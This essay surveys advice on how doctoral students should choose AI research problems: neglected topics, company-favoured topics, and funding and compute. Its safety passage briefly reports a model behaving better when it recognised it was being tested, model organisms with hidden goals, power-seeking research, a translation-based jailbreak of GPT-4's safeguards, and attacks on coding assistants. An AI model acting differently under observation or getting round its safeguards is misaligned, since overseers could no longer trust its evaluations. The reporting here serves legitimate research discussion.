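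LeCun has a stake in this alternative. In 2024 he joked that his advice to students amounted to "compete with me", while some people online suspected that Meta, which was building its own language models, wanted less competition. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, and Brown University's *2026 Lemley Lecture Featuring AI Pioneer Yann LeCun* (2026) lists him as executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company that develops world models. AMI Labs would benefit if more students trained in world models, but this doesn't prove the advice wrong, since people often found companies on ideas they sincerely believe in. A student who follows the advice now is also choosing a problem to which at least one company already devotes staff and money.

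### Niches, fundamentals and applications

Students can avoid crowded problems without betting on a replacement for language models. Togelius and Yannakakis suggest working in an established niche where large companies make little effort, and they describe AI for games as one. A riskier choice is a problem that almost nobody cares about yet. Fifteen years before their article, few people worked on procedural content generation, the automatic creation of things like game levels. Togelius and Yannakakis helped build a research community around it. Reinforcement learning researchers later began using the method because a program that trains on an endless supply of new levels can't memorise one.

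They acknowledge that working on neglected problems has drawbacks for a student's career. Large conferences such as NeurIPS may reject work outside their reviewers' interests, and media attention and funding may be harder to get. They decline to rank their strategies, which include analysing released models, starting a company and joining one. They have co-founded a games company themselves. Their advice is much milder than the motion AAAI debated in 2020, since they treat avoiding companies' problems as one option among many.

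In *There is Fun in the Fundamentals* (2025), Rieck gives new graduate students a different reason to work on something other than language models. Rieck calls research on them great, but writes that "it feels like it is an overcrowded field at the moment". Rieck advises learning the fundamentals of some branch of machine learning, such as learning theory or methods for data in the form of networks, because the fashionable topic may change quickly and because someone who understands one subject deeply will notice mistaken assumptions in others. This is a sensible hedge against a change of fashion, but Rieck gives only an impression that the field is crowded and doesn't measure it. A student could also learn the fundamentals and then apply them to language models.

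Another group of researchers recommends starting from a practical problem. *AI Research Driven by Real-World Problems*, in which the Montreal AI research institute Mila summarises a 2024 conference paper, contrasts this approach with research that aims to improve a general method on standard benchmarks. In application-driven research, doctors or climate scientists help define what a solution has to do, and the researchers design the method around those needs.

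A common complaint about such work is that it only helps one field. Mila's reply is that several widely used methods began this way. U-Net, for example, came from biomedical imaging, where researchers needed to outline cells but had few labelled pictures. The network shrinks an image to work out what is in it, then enlarges it again to mark where each thing is, and direct connections carry the fine detail across. Developers of image generators later adopted the design. In physics-informed neural networks, another of Mila's examples, training penalises the model both for missing the data and for breaking a known physical equation:

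total error = error on the data + weight × violation of the equation

The equation partly makes up for missing data, which helps when each measurement is expensive.

These examples show that applied work can produce general methods, but not how often it does. Companies also don't neglect all applied problems. They spend heavily on medicine, for instance. Mila complains mainly about other academics, who often dismiss such work as engineering or as outside machine learning.

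### Neural networks before 2012

People who favour neglected problems usually cite neural networks as an example. Togelius and Yannakakis write that all of deep learning comes from researchers who stubbornly worked on neural networks despite good theoretical reasons to expect failure.

Those reasons were serious. In the 2000s many machine-learning researchers preferred support vector machines, which separate two categories by the widest possible margin and whose training is mathematically guaranteed to find the best available boundary. Training a network with many layers has no such guarantee, and the signal that corrects the network's errors can fade as it passes back through the layers. Theory also suggested that a network with far more parameters than training examples would memorise the examples and do badly on anything new. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and within a few years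 most of the field had switched to neural networks.

The story supports the case for patience, but it gives weaker support to dividing problems between universities and companies. AlexNet came from a university group, but an industrial lab had helped keep the neglected idea alive. LeCun developed an important kind of neural network at AT&T Bell Laboratories, where it was used commercially to read cheques. Persistence also wasn't enough by itself, since neural networks began to outperform other methods when researchers had large labelled datasets and fast graphics chips. A student who took up neural networks in 1995 would have graduated long before then.

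The bigger difficulty is that people forget the failures. Other ideas also attracted a few stubborn people for twenty years, but led nowhere. There is no good count of them, and making one would be hard because failed ideas leave few papers and historians seldom cover them. The examples in *Choose Your Weapon* are successes, including the authors' own careers. If one neglected idea in 200 turned out like deep learning, the field might do well to support all 200, but 199 groups would have much less to show for their work. The success of neural networks is therefore a better reason for a funder to back neglected ideas than for a student to choose one.

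### AI safety as a test case

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Effective altruists recommended the field largely because so few people worked in it, which makes it a useful test of the neglectedness argument. In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 100 people worked in the field.

A 2020 forum post, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argues that such figures leave out academics whose ordinary research also helps with safety. Work on robustness, which means making systems reliable on unusual inputs, is an example. The post estimates that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, and it calculates the relevant share of their work as:

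relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work that makes systems more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capability work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term control of very advanced AI.

Suppose C is 50%, S is 5%, and both overlaps are 10%. The relevant share is then 1%, or 900 people out of 90,000. The post counts such work as 80% less effective than dedicated safety research, so those 900 are equivalent to 180 dedicated researchers, more than the roughly 110 who appeared in a 2019 review of the field. But if SL is 1% instead of 10%, the equivalent falls to 18. The result depends heavily on how much ordinary research carries over to the long-term problem, which nobody had measured.

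Commenters on the post thought that little of it did. One argued that alignment, getting an AI system to act as its developers intend, probably needs people deliberately working on it, and guessed that the dedicated community did about 70% of the work by value. Another pointed out that animal welfare can be neglected even though many academics study animals. The post's author had low confidence in the numbers but still considered safety highly neglected relative to its importance. The number of people working on a problem depends on how broadly one defines it, which weakens any claim that the problem is neglected.

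It also left open how much safety work companies would do for their own reasons. One commenter thought industry might take up the subject even if academia never did. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training, is a clear example. Researchers first developed it for safety, but companies would pay for it anyway because it makes chatbots much more helpful.

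In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each area of research, they considered whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

| Area of safety research | Papers | Company effort they expected |
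|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 | Continued |
| Mechanistic interpretability (explaining a model from its internal workings) | 19 | Continued |
| Robustness | 10 | Continued |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Continued |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Some increase |
| Honesty | 3 | Some increase |
| Safety by design (building AI that is safe from the start) | 2 | Little change |
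| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Some increase |
| Model organisms (models built to misbehave, for study) | 1 | Little change |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Little change |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 0 | Some increase |

This is a better guide for a student than a headcount alone because it gives reasons for the neglect. A company that builds a deceptive model for study may alarm the public, invite regulation and make itself easier to sue. When several companies' systems interact and cause damage, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to prevent the damage. Neither reason suggests that the problem is trivial or hopeless, which partly answers the main objection.

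Safety by design is less reassuring. It might require an alternative to deep learning, and it offers companies little benefit in the near term. But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long a leading supporter of one branch of it, moved away because it had become "increasingly pessimistic" about getting significant results in time. The institute wanted the work to succeed, so its pessimism is a warning that the problem may be intractable. Companies were also neglecting another branch, which seeks mathematical proofs that a system is safe enough, but it had £59 million from a British government agency.

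The paper counts are rough. Delaney and colleagues looked for papers on the companies' websites, and for others with a first author at one of the companies and certain terms in the title. This left out some of DeepMind's research on cooperation between AI systems. Arthur Conmy wrote in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post about the study, *IAPS* (2024), that the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. Companies also keep some safety work unpublished.

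Companies can also quickly take up a problem they had neglected. Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms to stay unattractive to companies, though they noted that Anthropic researchers had pioneered the method. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team was recommending model organisms for testing whether researchers could uncover a hidden goal. The study was more accurate about power-seeking, where it expected companies to become more interested if models began to misbehave. Lindsey now reports a growing need to investigate why models misbehave. A student who chose either topic in 2024 because companies ignored it could find many others working on it before finishing the doctorate.

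### When industrial labs change direction

The opposite happened with interpretability. Delaney and colleagues noted that it might suit universities, since it doesn't require the largest models and lends itself to publication. At the time, it was also one of the companies' most active areas. Two leading company teams have since moved away from trying to explain neural networks completely.

The Google DeepMind team announced its change of direction in December 2025. It had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to break another network's activity into separate, understandable features. The team was disappointed with the progress and wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt far out of reach.

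It preferred work like Anthropic's on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Anthropic's tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern linked to this recognition from the model's internal activity, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers had exposed the problem with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

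In December 2026 Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand fully how networks work, but over the previous year it had shifted toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that there were more and more misbehaving models to investigate. Another was that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from what they write.

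Companies have moved to work that produces results sooner and left a long-term problem behind. Whether this is an opening for universities depends partly on why the companies left. The urgent needs that Lindsey describes don't make full explanation harder to achieve, but Google DeepMind's disappointment is evidence that it may be intractable. The DeepMind team did not rule out success and called full reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but it urged academics as well as company researchers to take the more practical approach.

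Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will fail, and that researchers should make big bets with big payoffs. In 2022, researchers used more than two dozen attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words), each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team does this in new models that it trains to be easier to understand, and Gao concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests.

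One commenter on Gao's essay suggested calling a line of research promising if it could produce results after ten years. A university can work on that timescale more easily than a team planning 6 to 18 months ahead. But the Google DeepMind team thinks there is a real chance of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within two to five years. If it arrives that soon, research that needs ten years may take too long.

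*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, offered more optimistic evidence. Cammarata argues that many researchers misread the early evidence when they concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, a conclusion that led them to tools like sparse autoencoders. In the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, researchers had found almost no neurons they could easily interpret. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change in its size or training data, Cammarata could interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, suggested that roughly 90% of its neurons' responses had one main function.

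Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also not enough to explain how the neurons produce an answer together. But if Cammarata is right, some of the disappointment at Google DeepMind came from the tools, and a full explanation is easier to reach than the team believed.

Companies haven't abandoned the problem either. Gao works at OpenAI and Cammarata at Goodfire, a start-up. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on reverse-engineering networks. One more student would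 increase that effort by 0.5% to 1%, so the case for joining it depends more on whether Gao and Cammarata are right about tractability than on how few people still work on the problem.

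## The view that students should work on problems companies value

Zheng-Xin Yong studied language models as a doctoral student and mostly heard advice to choose a niche topic. In autumn 2024, during an internship at Meta AI, Yong wrote an essay recommending the opposite. *Few Things I Observed after Working in Hyped AI Research Areas* (Yong, 2024) makes the case in four observations. Another version has the blunter title "You should work on hyped stuff during PhD".

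Yong calls a topic hyped when people on X cannot stop talking about it, usually after a single paper has gained thousands of citations in under a year. In AI, hyped topics overlap heavily with the problems companies value, though the two aren't quite the same. GPT-3, one of Yong's examples, came from OpenAI.

Yong started in frame semantics, a part of linguistics that explains words through the situations they describe, and doubted that hand-written linguistic rules would ever work for every language. Around 2021, many linguists argued that language models only repeated their training text. Yong bet on the models anyway, reasoning that AlexNet had replaced hand-designed image features and that large language models could likewise replace hand-written linguistic rules.

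### Yong's four observations

Yong first argues that if the hype points in the right direction, students will end up working on the topic anyway and may as well start early. By 2024 nearly everyone in language research worked with large language models, some gladly and others because reviewers and funders pushed them to. The argument depends heavily on the hype being right. A student who joins the wrong trend early wastes more time, and pressure from reviewers is not evidence that a trend is right.

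Yong also addresses the fear of getting scooped, when another team publishes the same result first. Yong's team was halfway through collecting prompts that make models produce toxic text in many languages when Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI released similar work. The team stopped, but by then Yong knew which questions were still open. Within about a month, Yong and a colleague had written a paper on why training a model to avoid toxic text in one language can also work in others. Yong reports that a leading language-research conference accepted it, and concludes that hyped topics never get crowded because so much about them is unexplored.

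Third, nobody can tell in advance which easy projects will turn out to be minor. Yong and colleagues put harmful requests through Google Translate and found that GPT-4's safeguards did not work reliably across languages. The method was simple, but the result mattered to everyone who uses such systems in a language other than English.

This example also supports the case for neglected problems. Yong counts three other papers on the same weakness that appeared during the same period, so the field would have learned of it even if Yong had worked on something else.

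Finally, Yong warns that visible topics attract harsh critics. At NeurIPS in 2023 a prominent researcher told Yong, in front of a large group, that red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) was nonsense.

Yong's relaxed attitude to scooping has some support from structural biology, where researchers work out the shapes of proteins. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before either knew of the other's result. The losers' papers received 21% fewer citations. Biologists surveyed overestimated the loss, expecting it to be 59%.

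Students have more reason to worry than professors do. Novices who lost a race received 34% fewer citations for their later work than novices who won, while the gap for veterans was 16%. When a well-known lab beat an obscure one, its paper received 65% of the two papers' combined citations, but when an obscure lab beat a well-known one, its paper received only 46%. A student racing Microsoft is probably in the obscure lab's position. But an AI project is often easier to turn into something else, as Yong's was, than a project to find a protein's one correct structure.

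### What a company's interest is evidence of

Yong was somewhat reassured that more industrial labs were investing in AI safety. A stronger argument is that companies risk their own money, see how their products fail for millions of users, and have a reason to stop research that isn't producing results. Academics can keep working on a problem for years mainly because they review each other's papers, but when a company pays for research, at least someone outside the field expects to use the findings.

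However, companies value a problem by the revenue they expect from solving it. Hill and Stein restate an old argument from economics that markets may supply too little basic science because discoveries are hard to sell and own. Revenue is a fair guide to importance when the people who benefit also pay, as with a cheaper or more reliable model, but a poor one when the benefit goes to people who cannot pay, or to everybody at once.

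A small calculation shows how much a student should read into a company's interest. Suppose that one problem in five is really important, and that companies fund 60% of the important problems and 30% of the others. The chance that a funded problem is important is then:

(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 33%

The company's interest raises the chance from 20% to 33%. But if companies copy one another and fund both kinds equally often, the chance stays at 20%. Either way, the company's staff are already working on the problem, so a student would add less.

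### Feedback, readers and early entry

In a popular area, students can find out quickly whether an idea works, because other people have usually already built the tests, the code and the open-weight models. In *On Impactful AI Research*, an essay that Yong recommends, Khattab (2024) advises students to find a version of their problem that gives rapid feedback, such as a speed measurement or a test score.

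Students may then choose problems just because progress is easy to measure. Weights & Biases' *The Most Important Thing* retells the joke about someone who searches for a lost object under a light, though it fell by the fence. The equivalent in machine learning is spending a career improving scores on standard datasets. Fast feedback helps a project when the score measures progress on the actual question, and companies' involvement does not guarantee that it will.

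Popular areas also have more readers. Sjögårde and Didegah's *The association between topic growth and citation impact of research publications* (2021) compares the citations of 2015 articles in eight disciplines with the growth of their topics, measured as average yearly output in 2016–2018 divided by that in 2013–2015. In all eight, articles in faster-growing topics tended to be cited more. In the discipline closest to computing, the odds of getting more than three citations were 1.86 times as high in a topic that doubled as in one that stayed the same size, after adjusting for the journal and the numbers of authors and references.

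Sjögårde and Didegah left out conference papers, which matter a great deal in AI. A further limitation for students is that the growth in the study came after publication, so the advantage went to people who were already working on a topic when it took off.

Physics gives an idea of how large the reward for being early can be. Newman (2008), in *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication*, examined 2,407 papers on the theory of networks from a ten-year period. The first tenth averaged 101 citations each and the second tenth 26. Newman explains the gap with a model in which each new paper tends to cite papers that already have many citations. If t is a paper's place in the sequence, from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, the model predicts:

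average citations = r × (t^(−1/(α − 1)) − 1)

Newman's fit to the data gave r = 6.38 and α = 2.28. A paper a tenth of the way through the sequence should therefore have about 32 citations, and one halfway through should have about five. Later papers have had less time to collect citations, but in the model they never catch up.

Newman found no such advantage for early papers on adult neural stem cells, apparently because the topic was a branch of an established field and its first papers had plenty of competition for citations. Many hyped AI topics may be branches of established fields. Late papers can also do very well for their age. A 2006 paper on networks had only 63 citations, but it stood further above its contemporaries than the most-cited paper in the collection, which had 2,623. *Prediction of citation dynamics of individual papers* (2019) likewise concludes from several areas of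 physics that papers published long after a hot topic begins are not bound to be neglected.

It is harder to become known in a very large field. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, analysed 90 million papers across 241 subjects. They estimate that when a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 49% of new papers disrupt earlier work rather than develop it, but when it publishes 100,000, only 13% do. New papers in the largest fields were also less likely to ever become one of the most cited. Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers fall back on famous papers they already know. AI now publishes well over 100,000 papers a year. But the study compares whole fields, so it doesn't show whether new papers fare better in a small topic within AI, and Chu and Evans could not rule out other causes.

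Researchers who enter a topic before it becomes popular tend to be cited more, and a problem is usually already popular by the time companies employ hundreds of researchers on it. Yong made his choice in 2021, after a company had shown what was possible with GPT-3 but before ChatGPT drew in many more researchers.

Speed can also lower the quality of research. The model in Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* predicts that the most promising projects attract the most competitors, who then rush. Stein (2021) reports that this happened with protein structures. Teams finished the more promising ones faster but did them less well, though the pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

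### The bitter lesson

Yong's bet on scale follows Sutton's argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Building in knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off and a simpler method with far more compute overtakes it. In chess, for example, researchers spent years teaching programs what people understood about the game, but in 1997 a machine that relied on massive search beat the world champion.

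Sutton writes that the extra compute arrives over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", so a specialised method could look successful in a student's thesis and be obsolete soon afterwards. Yao writes in *The Second Half* that one general recipe now handles software engineering, creative writing and olympiad-level mathematics, while many researchers spend a whole doctorate on one narrow part of such a task. Wei reports in *Practicing AI research* that he avoids task-specific projects and that he left medical imaging for language research after making little progress.

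But the lesson is about methods, and a student can apply a general method to a problem that companies neglect. A method that scales may also be unpopular for a long time, as neural networks were before 2012. Sutton does not treat the lesson as a reason to follow the field. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, he complained that AI is "subject to bandwagons and fashions" and was content to be out of step with it for decades.

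Sutton also told Patel that language models may not be a good example of the lesson because they absorb so much human knowledge from text. He predicted that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* develops the point about human knowledge. A chess program can generate endless data by playing itself, but somebody has to write the text that a language model learns from. This distinction is now less clear, because models like DeepSeek-R1 also learn from their own attempts. Sutton accepts that this can work for mathematics but thinks learning about the physical world is different.

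Popular general methods can be overtaken too. Sutton counts hidden Markov models, a statistical approach to speech recognition, among the methods that beat hand-built knowledge. But *Headroom for AI development* describes speech researchers spending decades on these models at the expense of alternatives, until deep learning replaced the models. A student who had followed the crowd to the more scalable method would still have had to change course.

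This is one reason to consider the skills a project teaches as well as its results. Students who work on popular models learn to run experiments, build datasets and use widely shared tools, and they can apply much of this to another project, as Yong did. But someone who only trains a model to imitate a company model's answers may learn to operate the software without learning how to find a good research question.

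### Popular models, neglected questions

Some researchers accept that students should work with the systems companies care about, but want them to ask different questions. Khattab recommends choosing a problem that is not yet mainstream but will be hot in two or three years, working out which solution everybody will try, and starting where that solution will get stuck.

Khattab's search system ColBERT came from this approach. In late 2019 researchers were using BERT, a language model from Google, to find relevant documents, but a query could take 30 seconds. The obvious fix was to compress each document into a single list of numbers and compare it with the query. Khattab expected others to do that, asked where it would fail, and built a method that keeps a separate list for each word and compares the words at the end. Such searches now take about 30 milliseconds.

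A commenter in KraftyOne's Hacker News thread on *On Impactful AI Research* thought this horizon was too short for most students. The commenter argued that half of IBM and Google might be competing with them before their first paper came out, and that work that will be useful within a year or two belongs in industry. The commenter's own work on each year's fashionable topic had been interchangeable with other people's, while some of the best projects had taken a year or two to work out what the problem was. Khattab also picked the two successful projects in hindsight, having led both, and students who guessed wrong about the next hot topic are less likely to publish advice.

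Other versions of the middle view don't require a forecast. *Open problems in LLM Theory, DL theory, and the theory of theory*, a talk by the New York University theorist Telgarsky, sets out mathematical questions about language models and offers suggestions for junior theorists. Yao wants researchers to spend less effort on solving set tasks and more on deciding what AI should do and how to measure it. The ICLR essay calls for more work on data attribution, which traces a model's output back to the people whose writing it learned from, so that they can get credit and have a reason to contribute.

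Yong's test of GPT-4, one of the best examples in an essay about hype, also addressed a neglected problem. GPT-4 was as popular as any model in the world, but its safety in less widely used languages had received little attention. The problem did not stay neglected, since three other teams had the same idea. Data attribution may be less likely to attract several teams at once, because a company that could show whose writing its model relied on might have to pay the writers.

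## The view that institutions, not students' choices, need to change

A student's choice of problem often doesn't affect what the field works on, which limits what advice about choosing one can achieve. A professor with a grant for faster language models has to hire someone to do the work. If one applicant turns the place down, another will probably take it, and the field will get the same research. A student with an unrestricted fellowship can add work on a neglected problem, but someone has to pay for the fellowship. Some researchers would therefore rather change who funds AI research and who owns the computers than change the advice students get.

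### From owning computers to shaping questions

*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Meredith Whittaker, 2021) argues that companies' control of data and compute lets them influence what academics find out about AI. Critics call this capture, meaning that dependence on company resources shifts academic research toward company interests. Whittaker used to lead a research group at Google and is now president of the Signal Foundation, which runs a private messaging app.

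Whittaker argues that the celebrated AI advances of the 2010s came mainly from data and compute that a few companies controlled, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. One of her examples is AlexNet, which combined an old idea with newly plentiful data and fast chips.

If progress depends on scale, universities that want to study modern AI need help from companies that operate at that scale. Universities use company data and cloud services, and companies sponsor doctorates and open offices on campus, according to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*. A professor who relies on this support and publishes an unwelcome finding may worry that the company will refuse the next request for data, even if nobody there has threatened to.

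Companies can also influence how researchers frame a question. In a passage that Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris, shared on a mailing list, Whittaker criticises "bias bounties", which reward people for finding unfair behaviour in a system. She argues that they treat discrimination as a fault in the code and make engineers the judges of it. The process excludes scholars without computer science training, who might ask whether anyone should use the system at all. On this account, a student could easily get funding to measure errors in a face-recognition program, but would struggle to get it for research on whether the police should have one.

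Whittaker compares industry's influence on AI research with that of the US military during the Cold War, when it paid for much of American science, shaped what academics studied and punished some who dissented. She wants researchers to talk openly about their dependence on companies. She also wants academics and technology workers to organise so they can protect one another if they speak out.

Her claim about breakthroughs is stronger than the argument requires. DeepSeek, for example, improved its models with a new training method as well as more computing power. But even if half of all progress came from new ideas, researchers would still need chips to test them.

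A blog post with the same title, *The steep cost of capture* (2025), objects that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also built large language models, although none of them was an established technology giant. It describes a race between old and new companies, rather than a few incumbents protecting their power, as Whittaker does. The post concedes that academics still depend on industry's goodwill, but competition may help them a little, since a professor who offends one company can ask another for support.

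Whittaker's argument is weakest where it moves from researchers' dependence on companies to companies' control over research. In 2021 researchers could use GPT-3 only through a service that OpenAI could withdraw, but today a student can download a company's open-weight model and publish criticism of it without asking anyone. But the download doesn't include records of how people use the company's products, so research on how those products affect users often still needs the company's cooperation. The argument is therefore more convincing about research on companies' conduct than about research on how models work.

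### The tobacco comparison

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) tried to count academics' ties to large technology companies and compared those companies' funding with the tobacco industry's. In 1954, after reports had linked smoking to lung cancer, tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to cooperate with the people responsible for public health and set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers.

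Much of the research was good. But lawyers usually decided what to fund, and most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The council paid for basic research on cancer and for studies of other possible causes of lung disease, such as keeping pet birds. A cancer biologist could take the money, do honest work and never study cigarettes. This part of the comparison bears most directly on students' choices, because the companies could change what scientists studied without asking anyone to falsify a result.

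Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding can serve the same purposes as the tobacco industry's. It can improve a company's image, give the company influence over universities, shape researchers' questions and help the company find sympathetic academics. They don't claim that the companies intend all this. Lawsuits made the tobacco industry's internal documents public, but nothing similar has happened to technology companies. According to one leaked document, Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their research. That instruction was for employees, and Abdalla and Abdalla can only suggest that grants to professors might go through a similar review.

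To count the ties, they listed the tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They checked the professors' websites and CVs for awards or grants from any of 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Huawei. A broader count added professors who had ever worked for one of the companies, even as interns, or had received graduate or postdoctoral funding from one.

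| Professors | Number | Direct company funding, where known | Any financial tie, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 135 | 48 of 83 (58%) | Unclear |
| With at least one AI ethics paper, 2015–2020 | 49 | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The broader figure for AI professors is unclear because the published numbers for the four universities don't add up to the published total.

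These percentages leave out professors whose funding Abdalla and Abdalla couldn't determine. The direct-funding count left out 118, so the true share for all computer science could be from 29%, if none of them had company money, to 73%, if all of them did. Professors who had company money might also be more likely to publish a detailed list of awards, which would make 52% too high.

The count also treats a small award from fifteen years ago the same as a large current grant. It measures how many professors have ever received company money, so it is a poor measure of how many depend on it. Abdalla and Abdalla did not check whether anyone changed topics after receiving an award. Professors who wrote about ethics received direct funding at the same rate as AI professors in general. That is a problem if ethics research needs special independence, but it does not suggest that companies singled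 out their potential critics.

Their evidence about events is more direct. All but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness held at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had an organiser with a current or recent job at one of the companies, and the exception featured four heads of AI at large banks. Workshop organisers choose speakers and papers, so they can influence which questions researchers in a new area take seriously. But company researchers were common throughout NeurIPS, and the workshops might have covered the same subjects without them.

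Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the tobacco analogy is imperfect. People generally think technology companies have done more good than harm, and it is easier to show that smoking caused a death than that a recommendation algorithm damaged democracy. They chose the analogy partly because it provokes a "negative gut reaction", which they found made academics more willing to consider conflicts of interest. This may have been effective, but disgust at cigarette companies is not evidence about Google.

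The two industries have also wanted different things from science. Tobacco companies already had a product and needed people to doubt a particular finding. AI companies usually want research on their products to succeed, and a false result about how to train a model would cost them money. The analogy therefore works better for studies of AI's harms, where a company may prefer not to know the answer, than for most technical research.

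### Replies to the capture argument

One reply is that company money pays for work that would otherwise not exist. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that most research supported by technology companies leads to real advances. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* notes that university researchers increasingly use software and models developed by industry, although it also reports scientists' concerns about corporate influence. A company grant adds research when it creates a new doctoral place, but it may only change the student's topic if the student would otherwise have had a public fellowship. Funding records rarely show what the student would have done instead.

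Public funders steer research too, as Whittaker's own Cold War example shows. Widder (2026) describes a recent case in *IMHO*, a newsletter on US science policy. The NSF's research account was about $7.18 billion in both the 2024 and 2026 fiscal years. Within it, the budget for the directorate that promotes new technology and partnerships rose by 46%, from $618 million to $901 million, while the six traditional research directorates lost $860 million. Funding for social sciences fell by 40%, biology by 27% and engineering by 17%, although Congress had said that no directorate should fall by more than 5%.

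A student who avoids company money may end up following a government's priorities instead. It may be more useful to have several funders with different interests, so that a proposal one dislikes still has a chance elsewhere. Public money helps if officials don't simply copy what companies already fund.

Defenders of company funding also point out that academics often criticise the companies that pay them. Mohamed Abdalla, for example, had interned at Google and received some of his funding from the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. But Google fired Timnit Gebru after she criticised its work on language models, according to Biometric Update. A company can't dismiss a professor as it can an employee, but it can decline to renew a grant.

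A few cases can't establish how often academics hold back from criticising companies. Freedom to criticise is also only part of the issue, because a professor can publicly criticise a company and still work full-time on a problem the company chose to fund.

### Public compute

The most popular remedy is for governments to provide computing power to researchers who can't afford it. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF leads. Researchers apply for time on public supercomputers or access to company services, and the programme also offers data, models and training.

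People disagreed about the idea before it was put into practice. *Democratize AI?* (2021), by the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, and the research group Data & Society, argued that the government could build such a system quickly only by renting it from the largest technology companies. Whittaker told FedScoop that this would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". The two organizations wanted the government to consider other ways of reducing the companies' power and to spend more on democratic control of AI.

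*Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, a reply in The Hill, argued that companies already dominated AI and would dominate it more if the government did nothing. Most of its four authors were from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, which had led the call for the programme. They proposed that the government buy commercial computing at first while building its own, because several universities had found that commercial services cost three to eight times as much as their own systems. They expected wider access to bring in social scientists and people who wanted to audit AI systems.

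They also gave an example of free access changing what researchers studied. Until 2008, the US Geological Survey charged about $600 for a satellite image. After it stopped charging, researchers used the images to study poverty, urban sprawl and changes in wildlife habitats. This example supports public data more than public compute, because the images showed particular places and suited particular questions, while a chip can run any experiment, including one that companies are already running.

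NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. It has since connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 the NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a permanent operations centre. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the money covers management and coordination but can't be spent on research or new machines.

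The critics were partly right about dependence on companies. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* lists 28 private-sector contributors alongside 13 federal agencies. But researchers have also used public machines such as DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

The projects the NSF highlights vary in how much reason companies have to work on them. One team trained a model to identify agricultural pests, and another worked on planning radiation treatment for cervical cancer. A third found that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert malicious code. Another project will let academics examine the internal computations of large language models, and a team at Cornell tested whether AI systems could tie and untie knots in a simulated world. Companies have good reasons to care about secure coding assistants, but less reason to identify pests for farmers.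 The NSF chose these projects to show the programme at its best, so they may not be typical.

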